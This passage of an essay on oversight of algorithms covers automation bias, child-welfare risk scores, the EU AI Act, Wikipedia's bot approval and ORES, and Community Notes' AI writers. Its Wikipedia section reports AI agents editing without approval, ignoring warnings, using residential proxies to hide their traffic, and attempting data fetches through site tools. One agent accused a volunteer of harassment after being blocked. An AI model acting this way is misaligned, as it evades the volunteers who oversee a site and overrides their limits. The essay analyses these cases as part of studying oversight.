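- **"Meaningful" human involvement (7 documents).** None of these defines "meaningful" precisely. Between them they suggest that overseers must be able to overrule the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its advice.

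An agency can satisfy the first approach by having a clerk approve whatever the software produces. This approach also fails to cover most of the systems that people object to, because a judge or a social worker already makes the final decision. A right to review afterwards helps only people who know about it and are able to wait.

### Following bad advice and overruling good advice

The other two approaches depend on how well people judge a program's advice. Psychologists have found two opposite tendencies: automation bias, in which people follow a program despite evidence that it is wrong or miss a problem because it raised no alarm, and algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a program after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that most evidence for automation bias comes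 from diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where there is a right answer to discover, while most evidence for algorithm aversion comes from forecasts, such as whether a defendant will return to court.

The police and the courts roughly fit this pattern. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong match. American judges, by contrast, often overrule a program's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. A study of bail in Kentucky found that the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

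People may also correct mistakes in only one direction. Officials in Maryland sometimes miscalculated the sentence recommended by the state's guidelines. Judges tended to discount the recommendation when the mistake made it too harsh, but they were more likely to follow one that was too lenient for a violent offence.

Green found little evidence that the usual remedies work. In experiments, explanations led people to trust a program more even when it was wrong, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. He also raised a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

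### Who takes the blame

The second part of Green's argument concerns the people who choose the system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thought this reasoning was circular. There is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court still had to decide whether the program was accurate and fair enough to do so.

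After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green assigned some responsibility to the officers but more to the chief and the vendors, because they had chosen to use the system.

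Better overseers would not fully answer this objection. If a city should not be tracking people's faces at all, an officer who catches every false match only makes the tracking more efficient.

### Staff who caught mistakes in Allegheny County

Green acknowledged one body of evidence, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that people can correct an algorithm. When somebody reports that a child may be at risk, hotline staff there decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records about the family to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk referrals, investigation is the default and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

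For a time, a technical fault fed the tool some wrong information, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out the correct scores and studied decisions on 11,802 referrals. Staff relied on more than the displayed score. Among referrals displayed at 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings supported these choices. They opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

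Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the referrals that the tool labelled "mandatory", and 57% of those that should not have had that label. The original call may have justified some of these investigations, but staff also needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case, which probably discouraged them from dropping cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought two conditions had helped. Staff could still see the underlying records, where the correct information remained, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The second condition won't last, because the job has high turnover and the people best able to catch errors will gradually leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced staff followed the scores more closely than senior staff who had made these decisions without them.

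Staff also reduced racial differences in the tool's recommendations. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compared staff decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
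|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool alone (hypothetical)** | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| **Staff using the tool** | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

One reason was that staff discounted old records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who saw no relevance in a prison term from ten years earlier. It is less clear whether staff were more accurate than the tool alone. The tool was 4.5 points more accurate in the first analysis, but staff were 2 points more accurate after the county supplied corrected data.

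The gap for the tool alone depends on the cut-off. If the county had investigated only the children with the "mandatory" label, the rates would have been 32.5% and 20.8%, a gap of 11.7 points. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, called the whole comparison theoretical because nobody designed the tool to work without people. They compared staff decisions before and after the tool arrived. Before, referrals involving Black children were 11 points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children, and the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. Two of these three authors helped develop the tool. Stapleton and colleagues' figures, which cover fewer years, show a smaller fall, from 7.8 points to 7.1. But the studies are compatible. Staff with the tool seem to have treated families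 more equally than the tool alone would have, and somewhat more equally than staff did without it.

### A randomised trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a stronger test from another American county, a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They could look up a risk score from 1 to 20, but only for a random selection of families. They were free to ignore the score, and they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

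Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Investigations of high-scoring children did not increase either, so the teams were not simply following the scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the score, the teams spent less effort piecing together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance, and only 4% of the children were Black.

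The trial shows that a score can help staff. It is weaker evidence that staff can correct a score, because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to simulate this. They estimated that the algorithm alone would have done worse than staff using the score. They also found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams. Several people discussing a case may therefore oversee an algorithm better than one person does, although everyone in these teams worked for the agency.

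Even in a team, staff give some scores more attention than others. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. This may help explain why understated scores misled relatively few people in Allegheny.

Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is therefore too broad for child welfare. But the favourable results came from staff who had other information, relevant experience and permission to disagree with the algorithm. An agency cannot assume its own staff will do as well, so Green's demand for evidence still applies.

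### The individual overseer in EU law

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on individual overseers. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public services. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

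- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

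This list closely resembles the three elements of "meaningful" oversight that Green had criticised. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act concentrates on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a caseworker with two minutes for each file may understand automation bias and still accept the score. Much will depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Only an experiment can show whether people press a stop button when they should, since a checklist can merely confirm that the button exists.

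Article 14 does not yet apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

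### Making the agency prove its case

Green's alternative, which he called institutional oversight, has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report to justify the algorithm. The agency must show that the use does not cross a "red line", since he thought some uses, such as facial recognition by police, were unacceptable however accurate the software became. It must then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection.

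| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm assists only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mainly or entirely decides | People decide; the algorithm assists only if research shows a benefit |

Child-welfare screening needs a lot of discretion, so even a good algorithm could only assist, and only if there is evidence that it helps. Grimon and Mills's trial provides such evidence.

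If people will work with the software, the agency must also test how well they perform together. Green suggested starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then repeating them with the professionals who would use the system. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggested that decisions would improve and that staff could do the oversight expected of them. After adoption, it would keep monitoring the system's use, for example by checking whether staff override the software more often for one racial group.

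In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for democratic approval. Green's model for local government was an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. It requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and obtain the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he suggested the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

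These two models give the public very different amounts of power. Cambridge's council has a veto, whereas under notice-and-comment the agency consults the public but makes the final decision itself, subject to court review. Only the Cambridge model gives a body outside the agency the power to compel change. The public also lacked that power in the chatbot consultations run by Anthropic and OpenAI.

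### A council chosen by lot

Green left the second stage largely to existing institutions. Federica Carugati, who studies ancient Athens, proposed a new one in *A Council of Citizens Should Regulate Algorithms* (2020). Like Rahwan, Carugati wanted ordinary citizens to settle the trade-offs that algorithms involve.

Carugati's model was the Athenian Council of Five Hundred. Each year Athens chose 50 citizens by lot from each of its ten tribes. Nobody could serve two years in a row or more than twice in total. Carugati saw three advantages in these rules: many citizens, rich and poor, served; the council could draw on knowledge from every part of the territory; and members took home what they had learned. She did not want to copy Athens's exclusion of women, foreigners and slaves.

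A modern council would represent all American citizens, with members chosen much as courts choose juries. It would examine government systems using the agencies' own assessments and impact statements, and private systems using companies' internal audits. Journalists and campaigners could supply further evidence. She thought the council could either make binding decisions or advise an existing regulator.

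This last choice matters more than her article suggests. She described the Athenian council as in charge of all decision-making, but on major questions it mostly prepared business for the Assembly, a much larger meeting of citizens that took the final vote. Athens is therefore a better precedent for a council that investigates and recommends than for one that rules alone.

Her proposal and Green's complement each other. Green specified the evidence an agency must produce and would bar it from acting before approval, but he said less about who should judge. The judges she specified would have to rely on documents written by the organisations under review. A citizens' council that received the report Green proposed, including the experiments on oversight, would have much better material than an agency's description of its own system.

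### Extending control to companies

*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) sets out a weaker and a stronger form of democratic control. The weaker form covers only governments' own use of AI. Under it, citizens must be able to find out which systems the state uses, for instance through public registers like those in Helsinki and Amsterdam. The systems must operate under valid laws, and an authority independent of the executive must supervise them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons took the idea of an independent authority from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who wanted a separate "control" branch of government.

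The strong form of control covers all consequential AI, including companies' systems, from development to use. Citizens' assemblies would help exercise this control, and they could ask whether AI should be used at all in a field such as child protection. Bogiatzis-Gibbons complained that technical standards and expert committees usually do not address this question. Under Green's procedure, an agency has to answer it for its own proposals, but the procedure would not cover a private hiring program.

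### Cost, delay, expertise and representation

Review on this scale could be very expensive. Bogiatzis-Gibbons conceded that democratic decisions are costly and that "AI system" covers thousands of algorithms, many of them unimportant, so he wanted to limit the number of decision-making bodies. Green limited his procedure to high-stakes uses. That is reasonable, but an agency could then avoid review by calling its system low-stakes, so someone other than the agency should set the threshold.

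Delay is a more serious problem because it can also do harm. If the results of the child-welfare trial hold elsewhere, a county that spends two years reviewing a similar tool will fail to prevent some injuries. Green's proposed sequence makes this worse because it requires laboratory tests before any practical use, and no laboratory test can measure hospital admissions. Reviewers could reduce the problem by approving a small randomised trial with a fixed end date. But a hasty decision can also be hard to undo. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites Kentucky, which withdrew an error-prone program for detecting welfare fraud but did not recover the expertise its social workers had lost to automation.

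Randomly chosen citizens don't need to check the code themselves, which matters because critics may also doubt that they can understand machine learning. The citizens need to hear what the tests found and then decide, for example, how many needless investigations are acceptable to find one more child in danger. *Can AI make democracy fairer? (2021)* notes that citizens' assemblies in France and the UK drafted measures on climate change, and that assemblies in Ireland led to constitutional changes on abortion and same-sex marriage. In Ireland, though, the electorate made the final decision by referendum. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warned that experts can capture an assembly unless it also hears from rival experts.

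Representation is the hardest of these problems. Selection by lot reflects the whole population, but an algorithm may mostly affect a small part of it. In Allegheny County, 13.5% of residents are Black, while more than half of the referrals involve a Black child. A jury of 12 residents chosen at random would have fewer than two Black members on average, and might include nobody whom the county had ever investigated. Carugati accepted that some decisions might need a council closer to the people concerned. Organisers could reserve seats for them or consult them separately, as Amsterdam did with welfare recipients. Somebody must still decide who counts as affected, which Bogiatzis-Gibbons pointed out is hard to establish and can change quickly.

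## Wikipedia: volunteers who approve, watch and block bots

English Wikipedia already has a version of the review Green wanted, in which a committee examines software before anyone may use it. Wikipedia's version covers bots, which are programs that automatically fix links, move pages between categories or undo vandalism. Dalgali and Crowston report in *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots* that bots made about 15% of edits across all language editions in 2014.

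Volunteers make up the committee, write the rules, watch the bots and shut them off. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that owns the servers, leaves editorial decisions to them except in rare cases, such as when content breaks American law. Volunteers therefore perform all four functions of oversight, including compelling change, which the chatbot consultations left to the companies.

### Applying and passing a trial

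Wikipedia's bot policy requires permission for bots because they can edit far faster than people, each edit gets less scrutiny, and a malfunctioning bot can cause severe disruption. The operator must register a separate account for the bot, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and repair any damage it does. The operator then posts a request on a public page, explaining what the bot will do and how often it will run, and linking to discussions in which other editors supported the idea.

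The Bot Approvals Group decides whether to approve a bot's task. Its members have programming experience and join after a seven-day public discussion. They check that the bot is harmless and useful, doesn't waste server resources, and performs only tasks that have consensus, meaning broad agreement among the editors who discussed them. Any editor may comment. A member usually allows a short trial, and the operator then reviews the edits and fixes any mistakes. If the group approves the task, a bureaucrat (a volunteer who can assign account permissions) marks the account as a bot.

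DannyS712 bot 33 went through this process in 2019. The number refers to the task, because a completely new task usually needs its own approval even if the operator already runs other bots. In a trial of 52 edits, the operator, DannyS712, did the first few by hand to perfect the search pattern, previewed the rest, and reported on 29 April that there were no errors. The group approved the bot. The report was the operator's own assessment, but anyone who doubted it could look up all 52 edits.

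This is a small version of the evidence Green wanted from government agencies, but Wikipedia can start with a live trial rather than a laboratory test because somebody can undo 52 bad edits in a few minutes.

Dalgali and Crowston analysed 100 requests to find out what influences the group. Phrases they linked to usefulness, such as "looks good", were common in successful requests. They found no common phrases about harmlessness, although the policy lists that requirement first. I wouldn't infer much from word counts, because a trial without errors is evidence that a bot is harmless as well as useful, whichever words people use to report it.

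The policy is strictest about tasks that need judgement. An unsupervised bot normally may not correct spelling, for example, because nobody can foresee every case in which an odd spelling is right. But it may revert vandalism if editors have agreed on an acceptable rate of false positives (good edits wrongly removed).

Approval may also make a bot's later errors harder to spot, because once a bureaucrat has marked an account as a bot, the list of recent changes hides its edits by default. To limit the damage from such errors, bots should normally make no more than 20 edits a minute.

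### A bot that was too prompt

A bot can pass its review and work correctly yet still cause a dispute, as HagermanBot did. Wikipedia's editors expect one another to sign their comments on discussion pages, and this bot added signatures for people who had not. According to Dalgali and Crowston's summary of a study by R. Stuart Geiger, the bot at first misidentified some comments, and its operator, Hagerman, fixed the fault. Once the bot was working as intended, some users became angry because it signed their comments before they had time to do so themselves, and Hagerman had to change it again.

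The review had established that signing comments was useful, but not how strictly to enforce the custom. People had enforced it loosely, since no one would chase every missing signature within seconds. A program that never overlooks a missing signature turns the custom into a strict rule, even if the written guidance stays the same. A trial that only counts errors will miss objections to this change, because the bot has made no errors.

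### Undoing edits and blocking accounts

Wikipedia publishes edits immediately and relies on people to check them afterwards. Each edit appears in the page's public history beside the account that made it, and editors can restore the earlier version. Volunteers called patrollers look through new edits on their own initiative, and other editors complain when they come across a problem. McCubbins and Schwartz call these two kinds of oversight police patrols and fire alarms.

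An editor who notices a minor fault in a bot should write to its operator. If the fault is serious, the editor can use the stop button that many bots have on their user pages. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, the editor can use a public noticeboard to ask for the bot to be blocked. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, may immediately block a bot that is unapproved or does more than its approval allows. Anyone can also ask for a review of an earlier approval, which may lead to new conditions or to the bot losing its permission.

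The policy applies even if a user says the account isn't a bot. Users who edit at high speed and make mistakes that an attentive person would not make must stop or they may be blocked. This rule covers edits made by a program, a person or both.

### Splitting up the work of machine learning

Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, calculated that volunteers checking ten edits a minute would need 483 hours to patrol the 290,000 edits made each day across all language editions. A program that safely sets aside 90% of the edits would cut this to about 48 hours.

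But for years only a few programmers could build a program that scored edits in real time. In Wikipedia's first 15 years, just three projects did this for a whole language edition, and all three began with English. The people who built the early tools mostly wanted to remove vandalism quickly. Newcomers who made honest mistakes received impersonal standard warnings, and Halfaker and Geiger cite research that attributes a steady decline in the number of editors to this treatment.

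In 2015 the Foundation launched ORES, a scoring service intended to let more people take part. Aaron Halfaker led its development. ORES separated four jobs that the same engineers had usually done together.

| Job | What volunteers did |
|---|---|
| **Choosing training data** | Labelled past edits as damaging or not, and as made in good faith or not |
| **Building models** | Supplied a list of exaggerated Portuguese words, such as "brilliant", to help a model judge articles |
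| **Auditing predictions** | Listed good edits that the Italian model had wrongly flagged |
| **Acting on predictions** | Built tools that used the scores, including one that suggests improvements to students' drafts |

Patrollers wanted to treat vandals quite differently from beginners who had broken a rule by accident, so the team built separate models for damage and bad faith. When volunteers labelled edits for training, the software hid who had made each edit to reduce bias against certain kinds of editor.

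ORES estimated the probability that an edit was damaging, and the people who built tools with it decided how high a probability should trigger action. Halfaker and Geiger give figures for a cut-off of about 0.3. Out of 1,000 edits, it would flag 120 for review, of which about 26 would be damaging, and it would miss another nine damaging edits. This works well for a patroller, who has 880 fewer edits to read and can quickly dismiss false alarms. A bot that reverts edits without human review would need a higher cut-off, because at 0.3 nearly four in five of its reverts would be mistakes. Its operator could query ORES for a cut-off at which at least 90% of flagged edits were damaging.

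Rahwan's oversight programs left this choice of threshold open. ORES let different tools use different cut-offs with the same model.

### How Italian editors found a fault

Italian Wikipedia was one of the first editions outside English to use ORES to find vandalism. The ORES team asked a volunteer called Rotpunkt how well the model was working. He set up a public page where patrollers could report its mistakes, and within several hours they were sorting the good edits it had flagged into groups by theme.

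One group contained corrections to the verb "to have". In Italian, "ha" means "has", but the model treated it as laughter. Vandals often write "haha" in English on other language editions, so the engineers had put such words on a shared list of informal language. They removed "ha" from the Italian list but kept "hahaha", then released a new model. Halfaker and Geiger say it showed clear improvements.

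A single complaint about "ha" might have looked like an isolated error. The patrollers found the cause because they could compare many errors and knew Italian. Halfaker and Geiger, who both worked on ORES or its design, admitted that the team might never have found the fault on its own.

After a year of using a model that rated article quality, Basque editors thought it gave too much credit for links to categories and asked the team to stop counting them. The new model scored slightly worse on the formal tests, but editors reported that it matched their own idea of quality better. The test score was a proxy for quality, and the editors were willing to accept a lower one. Their impressions may also have been wrong, but they were judging quality directly.

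Users could also test ORES by changing one fact about an edit and asking for a new score. In Halfaker and Geiger's example, ORES gave the same edit a 6.1% probability of being damaging if its author had a registered account and 8.8% if the author was anonymous. Rahwan's auditors would test hiring programs in much the same way, but ORES users didn't have to deceive the program's owner.

Volunteers shared control with the ORES team, which had to approve every model before it went live. This was a stronger role than the team had planned for itself. Volunteers who found a fault could stop using the scores, but they needed the engineers to repair the fault.

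Estelle Smith and colleagues found that people who worked with ORES wanted it to reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, encourage friendly contact with newcomers, and leave human judgement as the final authority. These aims can conflict. A bot that reverts vandalism by itself saves the most work, but people can then reverse its decisions only afterwards, when a newcomer whose edit was unfairly reverted may already have given up.

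The Foundation has since replaced ORES with Lift Wing, a service for hosting models, and introduced models that estimate how likely editors are to revert an edit. Past reverts provide training data without extra work for volunteers, but a model trained on them can reproduce the habits of hasty patrollers.

### AI agents that never applied

These controls depend on operators asking permission, or at least on their bots behaving like bots. AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a series of actions by themselves, can write fluent prose at a human pace, so a list of informal words won't catch them.

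In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting, and created several new ones. The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, describes what followed in *TomWikiAssist*. Patrollers, who review every new article, recognised the style as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. One editor silenced the agent by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and another blocked the account.

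A few days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked on its talk page what it had been for, since blocked accounts can usually still write there. The agent replied at length and named its supposed operator. Someone posted the string again, but it no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent then accused an editor of harassment, and editors removed its access to the talk page. It complained on its own blog, although it called the block itself "fair". According to Gizmodo, its operator called the ban an "overreaction" but conceded that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience.

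The block worked because Wikipedia controls its accounts, whereas the string failed because the operator controlled the agent. The agent was also easy to identify, since it had created new articles, which patrollers always check, and it admitted what it was when they challenged it. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had changed a range of articles, ignored warnings and used residential proxies to disguise where its traffic came from. They blocked that account too.

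The next day, editors accepted a stricter rule on text from language models. The old rule prohibited only using them to write new articles from scratch. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite any article content, because the results often break core content policies. Editors may still use a model to suggest small improvements to their own writing, provided they check the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reported overwhelming support among more than 40 editors. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, wanted it to deal with both people and agents.

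Proving that somebody has broken such a rule is harder than writing it. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains that the guideline warns editors not to reject text on style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model. Editors should consider whether the text meets the content policies and what else its author has done recently. There are no set penalties, though repeated misuse can count as disruptive editing, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

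### The Foundation's search for OpenAI's agents

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation published the results of an investigation into agents that it believed OpenAI had operated. It had started looking after other organisations reported that AI agents had misused their websites. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, quotes much of the statement. The Foundation found three kinds of activity:

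- **Edits without approval.** Almost all were tests, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few were "potentially malicious" attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites.
- **Misuse of Etherpad**, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. Some agents tried and failed to fetch data through it. Others wrote notes about their tasks, though apparently not to coordinate.
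- **Heavy traffic.** Agents made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May.

Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that the Foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

There was therefore almost no direct harm to Wikipedia's articles. English Wikipedia's policy allows operators to make a few test edits without approval in a sandbox, a page for practice. More worryingly, the Foundation had to investigate for itself to find out what had happened, and it was concerned at how much effort this took. OpenAI was better placed to know which agents were its own, but it has not always volunteered this information. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the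 year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. The Foundation wanted AI companies, at a minimum, to make their agents easy for website owners to identify.

### Whether approval and reversal still work

The approval process cannot test a bot whose operator never applies, but it lets administrators block an unapproved bot without proving that it has done harm. They still have to recognise the account as a bot, and a banned operator can come back under another name.

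Reversal works whenever somebody notices the problem, but language models have made problems take longer to notice. The estimate of 483 hours allowed six seconds for each edit, which is enough to spot an insult. Checking whether an article's references exist and support its claims might take a patroller half an hour, as long as 300 ordinary edits, while the agent may have written the article in a minute. Editors responded in 2025 by letting administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* said that being able to generate bogus content quickly is a problem without a way to delete it "just as quickly". The faster procedure helps only with obvious cases, since someone still has to check the plausible ones.

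Neither method works against heavy traffic, because an agent that only reads pages leaves no edit to revert. Only the people who run the servers can limit that traffic.

The known cases suggest that volunteers can still handle agents that make obvious mistakes or disclose what they are. How many more careful agents have gone unnoticed is unknown, because the record includes only those that somebody caught. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, favours keeping agents from editing at all. In University of Georgia's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he suggests that they could alert editors to obscure news but "can't really" be trusted to edit directly.

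### Why a benefits office is harder to watch

Wikipedia's volunteers can do this much oversight because its logs are public. The Italian patrollers could compare dozens of the model's mistakes, whereas a rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection. A welfare office or a bank could not publish its decisions in the same way because they contain details of people's debts and illnesses. It could publish error rates for different groups or let approved researchers examine the decisions, but outsiders would then see only what the organisation chose to release.

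Mistakes on Wikipedia are also easy to reverse. When an editor restores a page, the next reader sees the correct version. If an agency wrongly stops a family's benefit in March and restores it in June, the family may already have lost its home. Checking decisions like these after they take effect is therefore a poor method. Community Notes on the social network X is a closer model because volunteers rate AI-written notes before they appear, but in a benefits office the checkers would need access to the family's file.

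The biggest difference between Wikipedia's bots and credit-scoring programs is who can stop them. A Wikipedia administrator who sees a bot damaging articles can block it within minutes and discuss the block afterwards. Someone wrongly refused credit may be able to appeal, but a successful appeal usually corrects only that person's case, and the program keeps scoring everyone else.

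## Community Notes: volunteer raters decide which AI-written notes appear

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, attaches short corrections to misleading posts. Since September 2025 AI systems have been able to propose these notes, but X shows a note to everyone only if enough volunteers rate it helpful. Volunteers therefore judge each AI-written note before the general public sees it, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers approve a bot once and check its edits after it makes them.

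### How a note reaches the public

Twitter, now X, started Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a note and cites a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and software uses their ratings to label it "helpful", "not helpful" or "needs more ratings". Only notes labelled helpful appear under the post for all users. A label can change for two weeks and then becomes permanent. X publishes the scoring code and the ratings. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have copied the idea.

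At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A group that voted together could meet that target without persuading anyone else. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the replacement they had built at Twitter. It selects notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging.

### The scoring formula

The software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then predicts the rating that each rater *u* gives each note *n*:

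predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- ***μ*** is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- ***i*ᵤ**, the rater term, is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- ***i*ₙ**, the note term, is how helpful people find this note beyond what the rest of the formula explains. This is the note's score.
- ***f*ᵤ** and ***f*ₙ** are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction if both have the same sign and lowers it if the signs differ.

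The software receives no information about raters' politics. It finds the set of numbers that best predicts the real ratings, and people who consistently rate the same way get similar viewpoints. On X, these viewpoints match politics closely, with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right. To appear, a note must have a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass a few further checks.

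Suppose 100 equally generous people rate two notes. Ninety lean right (viewpoint +1) and ten lean left (viewpoint −1). The overall mean is 0.2 and every rater term is zero.

| | "Helpful" from 90 on the right | "Helpful" from 10 on the left | Total | Note's viewpoint | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Note liked by one side** | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Note liked by both** | 81 | 9 | 90% | 0 | 0.7 |

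For the first note, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for a rater on the right and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for one on the left, which fits every rating. Viewpoint explains the whole difference between the two groups, so the note's score is only 0.3. For the second note, each group's average rating is 0.9. Viewpoint explains nothing, so the score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The old 84% rule would have shown both notes, but the formula shows only the second.

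### Why a good note can fail

The software also penalises large values of each term, a technique called regularisation, which keeps a handful of ratings from having too much influence. It penalises the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoints, so when either could explain a pattern, the software attributes most of it to viewpoint. In the example, the penalties would lower the two scores to roughly 0.26 and 0.56 without changing the result.

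They matter much more for notes that few people have rated. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculated that under X's current settings each note in effect starts with about nine ratings that show no support. If a note has *k* real ratings, and they exceed what the other terms predict by an average of *r*, its score is:

*i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

Suppose five people from each side rate a note, and four on each side call it helpful. Their average rating is 0.8, which is 0.6 above the expected 0.2. The score is 0.6 × 10 / 18.97, or 0.32, so the note stays hidden. If 20 people rate it in the same proportions, the score is 0.41 and the note can appear.

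A "helpful" rating can lower a note's score. If the formula predicts that a very generous rater will give 0.8, a rating of 1 adds only 0.2 of support, which is less than the 0.40 average the note needs.

### Admitting AI writers

Anyone with a suitable X account can build an AI writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explained the controls on these programs in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X, so they were describing and evaluating their own system.

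A new AI writer must first pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent trial notes:

- At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
- A classifier must clear at least 98% of them of harassment and abuse.
- A model trained on earlier notes and ratings predicts how helpful people would find each one. At least 30% must score above the level that marks off the weakest fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the level that marks off the weakest twentieth.

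These checks keep out spam and broken software, but a working link doesn't show that the page supports the note. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the process. Of these, 32 had submitted notes for rating and 19 were still active.

An AI writer's daily quota then depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

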